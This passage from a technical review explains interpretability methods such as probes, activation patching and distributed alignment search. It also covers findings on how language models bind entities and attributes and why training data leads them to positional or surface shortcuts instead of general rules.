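The probe also doesn't show that the models have a general category. Everything it found could be stored as a list of 32 noun–shape pairs, without the overhypothesis that shape defines categories. The probe was also tested only on trained nouns, and it could hardly have succeeded on the novel nouns because their activations were nearly identical.

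*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for something inside a system to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on multiple-choice questions that asked for either the correct option or the incorrect ones. The researchers used shuffled labels to check that the two kinds of prompt produced distinguishable activations, then swapped the activations between prompts and found that the answers changed.

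### Swapping activations between two prompts

Such an exchange is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and record the answer.
2. Run it on a second prompt and save the vector at a chosen token and layer.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the vector at that token and layer with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.
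4. Compare the new answer with the answer that each hypothesis predicts.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this method to study binding, the process by which a model links things that belong together in a text, such as a person and a food. A simplified version of their prompts is:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
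| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. At that point the vector should contain whatever the model uses to look the answer up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider three possibilities:

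| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | What the model looks up in the original list | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| positional | "second pair" | the food in the second pair | jam |
| lexical | "Ann" | the food in Ann's pair | ale |
| reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | "pie" itself | pie |

If the vector contained nothing relevant, the answer would still be "tea". The prompts therefore work like a conflict item inside the model, with each explanation predicting a different answer.

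The models need the reflexive mechanism for some questions because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name with "tea" attached to it. It has to find "tea" first and get from there a pointer to "Tim", so it can have a pointer to the answer before it retrieves the answer itself.

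The model might also have answered "pie" because the researchers had copied the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". The model did not answer with the missing word when they repeated the swap at the same layer, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later. So the vector at the earlier layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt, and by the next layer it contained the answer itself.

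### Longer lists

Earlier studies had mostly found the positional mechanism, but the clearest evidence came from lists of only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups, some with three items each instead of two. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten.

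In Gemma 2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, the answer matched the positional prediction only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from neighboring groups, as if the vector encoded only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence for these middle positions. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it was the last.

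The researchers then built a simple causal model of how the three mechanisms combine. It gives each place i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ depends on p's position in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the place. To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and averaged the language model's probabilities for each combination.

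On combinations held out from the fitting, the formula agreed with Gemma 2 2B at about 95%. This isn't the share of answers it predicted correctly. It is a measure of how similar two probability distributions are, where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for a task about music when the formula includes only some of the mechanisms:

| Mechanisms included | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
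|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| no lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| no reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| no positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| positional only, exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every place | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

As with accuracy, the score of 0.95 should be compared with a baseline, and equal probabilities for all 20 places already average 0.50. An exact positional pointer averages only 0.44 because it gives no probability to nearby places. Replacing it with a bell curve raises the average to 0.76, which is more than half of the improvement to 0.95, and the other two mechanisms supply the rest. Each distribution is an average over 150 swaps, so the score is only weak evidence of how well the formula predicts an individual answer.

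When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the balance between the mechanisms changed little at first, even with ten times as many tokens. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional signal had nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

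### Is a positional pointer a shortcut?

"Always pick the last noun" is a shortcut because it selects the same position whatever the question is. With a positional pointer, the position depends on the question. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model has to find Tim, identify his pair as the fourth, and retrieve the food from that pair. This procedure works for any names and foods, including invented ones, in whatever order the pairs appear. That makes it more like an address than a guess based on position, and quite different from the preference for recent nouns that some models showed on COMPS.

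The pointer could still be a shortcut if it matches the wrong things. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding from earlier work that models match the order of entities to the order of their attributes. When asked about the second of three boxes, for example, a model retrieves the second fruit. In "Ann and Joe ordered ale and jam. The jam was for Ann, and the ale was for Joe", matching by order wrongly pairs Ann with the ale. A pointer to the clause that links Ann to the jam gives the right answer.

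In the lists Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, the second person and the second food are always in the second clause, so their experiment can't show which of these three positions the positional signal encodes. Sentences like the one about Ann and Joe could show this. If a model answers them correctly and a swap still moves the answer from one clause to another, the positional signal is part of a structured representation. If the model answers "ale" for Ann, the signal is a shortcut that happens to work on lists where the people, foods and clauses are in the same order.

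Errors in the middle of a list don't show whether the model uses the entity information either. A model that confuses the tenth pair with the eleventh has an imprecise pointer, but the pointer still depends on which entity the question is about. This resembles the misrepresentation that Geiger and colleagues describe, in which an internal state takes the wrong value and leads to the corresponding wrong answer.

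### More recent work on binding

Several papers from 2026 suggest that a single ordered list is too simple a description. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) points out that real texts give each entity several relations, such as where a person lives and what that person does for a living, so a model has to keep track of the relation as well as the entity. The paper describes the activations as a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation, where the model reads the attribute from the matching cell.

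A model also has to update its bindings when the situation changes, for example when someone moves an object from one box to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used causal interventions to find a small set of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that pass on the updated binding and use it when the prompt includes a question about the entity. The circuit supports this behavior in both Gemma and Llama models, but the binding is encoded clearly in both the queries and the keys (the vectors compared to determine which tokens a head attends to) in Gemma, and mostly in the keys in Llama. Models that give the same answers can therefore differ internally, and a result from one family may not describe another in detail.

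*Slot Machines* (2026) found that the vector at a single token can hold information about more than one entity, most reliably the current one and the one before it. But the tested models seemed able to use the information about the previous entity only in limited ways. A probe can therefore read information that the model may not fully use. The paper suggests that newer frontier models may have more sophisticated binding mechanisms.

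*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a useful way to check that an intervention changes the binding and not a particular name. The prompts contain two entities, each with an attribute, and the hypothesis is that the model gives each pair an internal label. To estimate a vector for each label, the researchers average the activations over many prompts that ask about the first entity, then over many that ask about the second. They subtract one average, add the other, and check whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. They estimate the vectors with half of the entities and test them on the other half, so a vector that contained only particular names would fail. With only two pairs, though, it is hard to distinguish an abstract label from a position in the list.

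### Category membership or similarity?

Binding gives a model the information that a wug is a robin. To infer that a wug can fly, the model must also apply the properties of a category to its members, which psychologists call property inheritance. It could do this using a taxonomy, a structure of categories in which robins and penguins are both birds. It could also use similarity, since robins resemble a typical bird more than penguins do. Similarity influences people too. In experiments from 1998, they were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

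Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The other half used non-members, some similar to the category and some not. The similarity scores in these examples come from people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out:

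| New property of birds extended to | Similarity to birds | Category rule | Similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagles | 0.95 | yes | very likely |
| penguins | 0.82 | yes | less likely |
| bees | 0.92 | no | very likely |
| cabinets | 0.08 | no | very unlikely |

Bees and penguins work as conflict items because category membership favors the penguin and similarity favors the bee. Overall, the models gave the answer that follows from category membership on 79–90% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the question switched to a different invented property, they correctly answered "No" 83–98% of the time, so they weren't simply answering "Yes" whenever a category and a member appeared together.

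The probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity. The rank correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for similarity based on human judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 for similarity based on how words are used in text.

However, a pure category rule would also produce a correlation. Suppose the members and the similar non-members are equally close to the category, and the dissimilar non-members, a quarter of all pairs, are further away. If similarity is ranked on a scale from 0 to 1, the members average 0.625 and the non-members 0.375. A model that answers "yes" for every member and "no" for everything else would show a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation would be higher if members are typically more similar than the similar non-members.

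A better comparison holds category membership constant. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models on average gave "Yes" a higher probability when similarity was high, for both members and non-members. They still mostly favored "Yes" for dissimilar members. So both factors affect the answer, and category membership seems to matter more.

To find out whether the two are separate inside the models, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an interchange intervention that swaps only part of a vector. Models often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons may miss it. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the method rotates the vectors from both prompts in the same way, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the swaps change the answers as the hypothesis predicts.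 The swapped coordinates form a subspace, a set of directions within the vector's full space. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as the share of new test swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained and tested the method on subsets that separated category membership from similarity. The subspaces that controlled the inheritance answers reflected both, so they conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. This is evidence against a pure taxonomy that ignores similarity, but a model might still represent membership separately from similarity at an earlier stage, then combine the two into a tendency to answer "Yes". A search for whatever controls that answer could find the combination.

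### Can a flexible method fit any explanation?

Distributed alignment search belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. Roughly, in this framework, a network implements a simpler algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. Researchers need an alignment map, such as the rotation described above, to specify which states correspond to which variables. A more flexible map makes a match more likely.

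Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that produces that answer. Because the map itself can compute the answer, the match is not evidence of how the network normally solves the task.

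This happened in one of the paper's experiments, which used Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the name that appears twice and answers with the other. When a flexible non-linear map was used to align this algorithm with the models, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The method also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

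One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. For the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after training, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But a linear map can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found the linear result intuitively convincing but could not give a formal reason to prefer it. The linear map also sometimes did better than the network, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

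Another reply is to test the map on entities that were not in its training data. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a map that works on new inputs can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. The study of binding labels included a test of this kind, using held-out entities.

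### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working variable, which they call a parasite feature. Their example is a made-up rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are").

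To see how a swap could seem to confirm this rule, take a model with two relevant numbers. The number g is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the verb. The number v determines the verb, which is plural if v is above zero. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so let v be −0.4 for each. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (g + v)/√2, w = (g − v)/√2

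Now swap only u from "the woman" into "the man":

| | g | v | u | w | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | −1 | −0.4 | −0.99 | −0.42 | singular |
| the woman | +1 | −0.4 | 0.42 | 0.99 | singular |
| the man, with u from the woman | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.42 | plural |

The swap turns the verb plural, although gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally. A swap between two masculine subjects would change nothing, so the made-up rule would pass every test of this kind. If v were further below zero, the rotation would not be enough, but a linear map that also stretches the coordinates could be.

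In Pythia 1B, a rotation alone had only a limited effect, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the false rule work much better. The same kind of map found a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B for sums such as 27 + 64. This case is more worrying because a researcher could easily believe that the model uses such a variable. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two coordinates, accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%. The model hardly needed the supposed variable, although they note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

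They also check where ordinary prompts lie in the two-dimensional space that the map finds. For real subject-verb agreement, singular prompts lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lie in the region that produces plural ones. For the parasite features, the two groups of prompts were clearly separate, but the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Researchers could apply the same check to the subspaces for property inheritance.

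The experiment with Ann's pie is less exposed to this problem because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole vector, without using a trained map to choose what to copy. But this method is less precise because it copies everything at that token, so researchers can only tell which piece of information changed the answer from how the two prompts were designed.

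## When does training produce a shortcut?

Next-word training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. If a surface rule already predicts the training text well, little error remains to push the model towards a more general rule. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends heavily on its training text, and a failure in one training set-up may not occur in another.

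### Why learning can stop at a surface rule

For each word of the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Training lowers the loss by pushing up the correct word's score, and the strength of that push is

1 − p

Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus of animals and tools has learned the frame rule ("breathe" after "See", "rust" after "Take") and gives the right word a probability of 0.99. Each sentence now pushes with a strength of only 0.01, and learning the category rule as well could hardly lower the loss. Now suppose 1% of the training sentences are conflict items such as "Take the fox, it can breathe", where the frame rule gives the right word a probability of 0.01. Each of these pushes with a strength of 0.99. Though rare, they supply half of the total push, because 0.01 × 0.99 equals the 0.99 × 0.01 from the ordinary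 sentences.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with a network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, the network needs both coordinates to separate the classes, and it learns to use both. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough, the network ignores the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not change this.

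*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the idea of gradient starvation to language models. It argues that grammar words and stock phrases are so common that they dominate training at the expense of the rarer words that carry the meaning. The paper doesn't test this claim with an experiment, and the claim doesn't quite follow from the mechanism. A common word contributes little to the gradient once the model predicts it well, while a rare word that the shortcut gets wrong still contributes a lot. Starvation is more plausible when the shortcut also predicts the rare words.

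Cacioli's sentence templates are uniform, but they don't determine which shape word fits each noun, so a model still has some prediction error to learn from. Once it has memorized the 32 noun–shape pairs, the overhypothesis that shape defines categories would hardly improve its predictions.

A shortcut can also become part of a more general mechanism. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) tracked a model as it learned to find the values of variables in short programs. The model first relied on heuristics tied to particular lines of the program. Interventions on its activations at different points in training showed that the model later built a general mechanism on top of these heuristics instead of replacing them.

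### Copying by position or by content

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) analyzes mathematically how training text can determine which of two rules a model learns. In the task, a trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed the first trigger. An induction head is an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. A positional shortcut instead uses the position of the second trigger to work out which position to copy from.

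In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, always equals the number before the second. The second trigger is then at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, so both rules are always right. Uneven spacing turns a sequence into a conflict item:

| Sequence (T is the trigger) | Use | Induction head | Positional shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c T X d e f T | training, ℓ = 3 | X | X (fifth token) |
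| a T X b c d e f T | test | X | c (fifth token) |

If ℓ is 3 in every training sequence, the shortcut needs only one link, from position 9 to position 5. If ℓ varies from 3 to 8, the shortcut needs six links, and only a sixth of the sequences train each one. The induction head works the same way at every length, so every sequence strengthens it. The shortcut still gives the right answer on every training sequence, but it is harder to learn.

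Kawata and colleagues measure this with the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. R compares the strongest single positional link with the combined signal from all lengths. The formula divides by ℓ because the model starts out attending equally to every token, so each token in a long sequence gets a weaker signal.

| ℓ in training | R |
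|---|---|
| always 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8) ≈ 0.27 |
| 20 to 25, equally often | 0.19 |

For a one-layer transformer and a simplified form of training, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether R is above or below a threshold proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of different trigger tokens. The model gives the right answer for every spacing when R is low enough, but fails on some spacings when R is too high. More triggers make the induction head harder to learn because each trigger provides only part of the signal for learning it, while the same positional link works for all triggers.

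In the researchers' example with two triggers, the strongest positional link should be roughly n × R times as strong as the induction signal. This ratio is 2 if ℓ is always 3 and 0.55 if ℓ varies from 3 to 8. In the trained models, the link from position 9 to position 5 dominated in the first case, and the induction signal dominated in the second.

A wider range of lengths is not always an efficient remedy. With five triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/5, equally common lengths would have to run from 1 to 83, but only to 12 if they started at 5.

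In experiments with one-layer models, accuracy on unevenly spaced sequences tended to rise as the range of ℓ grew, and more triggers made the task harder. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, with a less sharp transition. The wrong answers also suggest a shortcut. The researchers counted how often errors matched each of two rules, copying the token halfway along, as the positional rule predicts, and always copying from the earliest position that had been correct in training. Both kinds of error became rarer as the range grew.

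The proof simplifies the problem by giving each token the identity of the one before it, which an earlier layer would normally have to provide. An induction head is also far from a structured representation, because it copies whatever followed the current token last time, without any information about what the words mean.

### Diversity doesn't always favor the right rule

Varied training text helps only if the variety makes the shortcut less useful or harder to learn. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into yes/no questions, the task described earlier. The training questions fitted both a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and the correct hierarchical rule (move the main one). The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied only these:

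- Right-branching: My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait.
- Center-embedded: My unicorn who doesn't sing does move.

Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. None of the 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements to copy, but the models strongly favored that rule when all the statements they copied were center-embedded. Copying a statement gives no direct evidence about how to form a question, so the text that determines which rule a model learns can come from a different task. A model's failure to learn the hierarchical rule from a corpus with only one kind of sentence is therefore weak evidence about models trained on natural text.

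Qin and colleagues then varied how many different sentence structures the center-embedded statements had. With fewer than 5, the models memorized the structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, greater diversity in the remaining 1% led models to settle on the linear rule. Diversity encouraged the models to learn a general rule instead of memorizing, and the mix of sentence types determined whether that rule was linear or hierarchical.

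Other recent work links narrow training to narrow solutions. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), transformers trained on few topics behaved like predictors specialized in those topics, while those with more varied training adapted to the topic of the text they were given. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports that the more strongly training tied particular tokens to particular roles, the less accurate models were on prompts with the roles reversed, even though accuracy on familiar prompts stayed near its maximum. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on only one template per relation, so the dependence on templates they found may not extend to models trained on many forms of each relation.

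Even models trained on the same data can learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on the question task with 80 random seeds. When 90% of the relevant data favored the hierarchical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the conflict items, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. An average over the six-layer models would describe few of them, and a researcher who trained only one could have reported either result. Cacioli's five seeds per combination are better than one, but if one run in ten learned a different rule, there would still be a 59% chance that none of the five did (0.9⁵).

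### Which of two features does a model learn?

A pretrained model can already recognize many features of a text, so fine-tuning may only need to select one. In 2026, researchers tested which features a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, selects when two of them predict the label equally well. For example, they trained it to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on the other two combinations:

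| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | training, label X | test |
| Prose | test | training, label Y |

A model that had learned to recognize code would give English code the label X, while one that had learned to recognize Spanish would give it the label Y. The fine-tuned model chose Y, based on the language. The researchers ran 1,326 such tests, using 663 pairs of features drawn from a set of 37 and correlating each pair in both directions.

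Features that affected the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits ("leetspeak"), did especially well. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the model learned to separate emotional, false passages from flat, truthful ones. It then gave new flat passages the same label as the truthful ones, even when every sentence was false.

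The researchers gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, so that

average log-odds in favor of feature A ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The average covers the two test cells. A difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 that the model follows A. When the researchers estimated the strengths with one pair left out, they predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. The ranking was similar in four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92), which suggests that some preferences carry over between models. However, harmful advice was a more competitive feature in a 27-billion-parameter model.

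Giving each feature a single strength doesn't fully explain which one a model learns. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuned models learned neither and gave nearly every passage the same label. They scored at chance, but for a different reason from a model that can't recognize the features.

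Extra training examples often changed which feature the model relied on. The researchers added examples from a third cell of the grid, labeled according to the weaker feature, and tested the model on the fourth. The model switched to the weaker feature for 69% of the pairs, but consistently failed to switch when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Naming the intended feature in the fine-tuning prompt also helped. The evidence has some weaknesses, since language models wrote and checked the passages, AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail.

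### Practice at learning new words

Another approach is to make memorized facts about a word useless during training. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Minnow. A typical training sequence contains five sentences that use the same uncommon word, such as "ski", with the word replaced by a placeholder. The next sequence uses the same placeholder for a different word, so the model can't store one meaning for it and has to infer the meaning from earlier sentences in the same sequence. Unlike Cacioli's novel nouns, the placeholder has a trained embedding.

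The main test gives a model a new sentence and four sets of example sentences, each about a different new word. The model's answer is the set that makes the new sentence most probable. Chance is 25%:

| Model | Speech to children (%) | Mixed text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, new word deleted | 58.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, new word replaced with "dax" | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| small model trained from scratch with Minnow | 72.3 | 77.4 |
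| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with Minnow | 79.1 | 86.5 |

Matching Llama 3 is impressive for small models with about 100 million parameters, trained on 6 to 8 million tokens. But the first row shows that a model can often use a shortcut to match sentences even without the new word, because sentences about skiing resemble other sentences about skiing. The improvement from Minnow could therefore come from matching topics better.

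A second test removes this cue. The model sees one example of a new noun ("A ___ needs two people") and one of a new verb ("She ___ at the group"). It must then match an unrelated sentence, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", to the right example. Across six pairs of word classes, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 64% to 83% (chance is 50%) after Minnow training.

Before Minnow, the model matched 99% of the verb sentences correctly but only 43% of the noun sentences. Afterwards it matched 98% and 75%, so the improvement was more than a stronger preference for one answer. The original model was below chance on one of the two classes for four of the six pairs, while the fine-tuned model was above chance on both classes for every pair. However, each pair had only one example sentence per class, so the results on all 1,200 test sentences depend on at most 12 examples.

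Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the vectors for the placeholder and the marker between sentences, leaving the rest of Llama 3 unchanged. The model must therefore already have had most of what it needed to infer a new word's class, and its lower score with "dax" partly reflected how the test presented the word. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models use abstract categories. The method also uses only one new word at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model can handle two, such as "wug" and "dax", without confusing them.

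### How training on images changed a binding rule

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found a clearer change of rule. They trained a small transformer on lists such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B". When asked about "red", the model had to answer "item A". It learned to do this perfectly for lists of up to eight objects, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones.

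Internally, the model linked the question's color to a position in the first list, and each item to the position of its shape. It matched the two positions without combining "red" with "circle". This positional binding works for any order of objects, but it fails when the list extends to unfamiliar positions.

The researchers then trained the model on pictures of the colored shapes in place of the first list, and later switched back to text. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so matching places in a list no longer works. The researchers suggest that this pushed the model towards symbolic binding, which links the color directly to the shape. They tested this with the same kind of interchange intervention that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

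Pictures also take up many more tokens than short lists, so the model might simply have become used to larger position numbers. As a control, the researchers trained text models with 100 meaningless tokens between neighboring pairs, which the models could not attend to:

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists (%) | Main binding mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 37.2 | positional |
| text with meaningless tokens | 57.5 | mostly positional |
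| images, then text | 69.5 | symbolic |
| images, then text with meaningless tokens | 83.6 | symbolic |

The control raised accuracy by 20 points while the binding stayed mostly positional, so a higher score alone would not have shown a new rule. Image training scored 12 points higher than the control, but that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors (the two scores have standard errors of 3.3 and 6.8 points). The interventions are stronger evidence because all four text-only runs used positional binding and the image-trained runs consistently used symbolic binding.

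It is less certain that the images caused the change. Before the image training, the models also practiced a simpler text task, naming the shape that went with a color or the color that went with a shape, which directly rewards linking the two. The description of the text-only models doesn't include this practice, so a text model with the same practice but no images would be a useful further control.

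Buzeta and colleagues found a similar difference in larger models. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, scored 76.0%, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 2.46 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.82 in Qwen3-8B. In the two previous Qwen generations, the ratios of the image-capable and text-only models differed by only about 0.1. The paired models may also differ in other aspects of training. Even the text-only models had ratios above 1, so the small model's almost purely positional binding was not typical of models trained on natural text.
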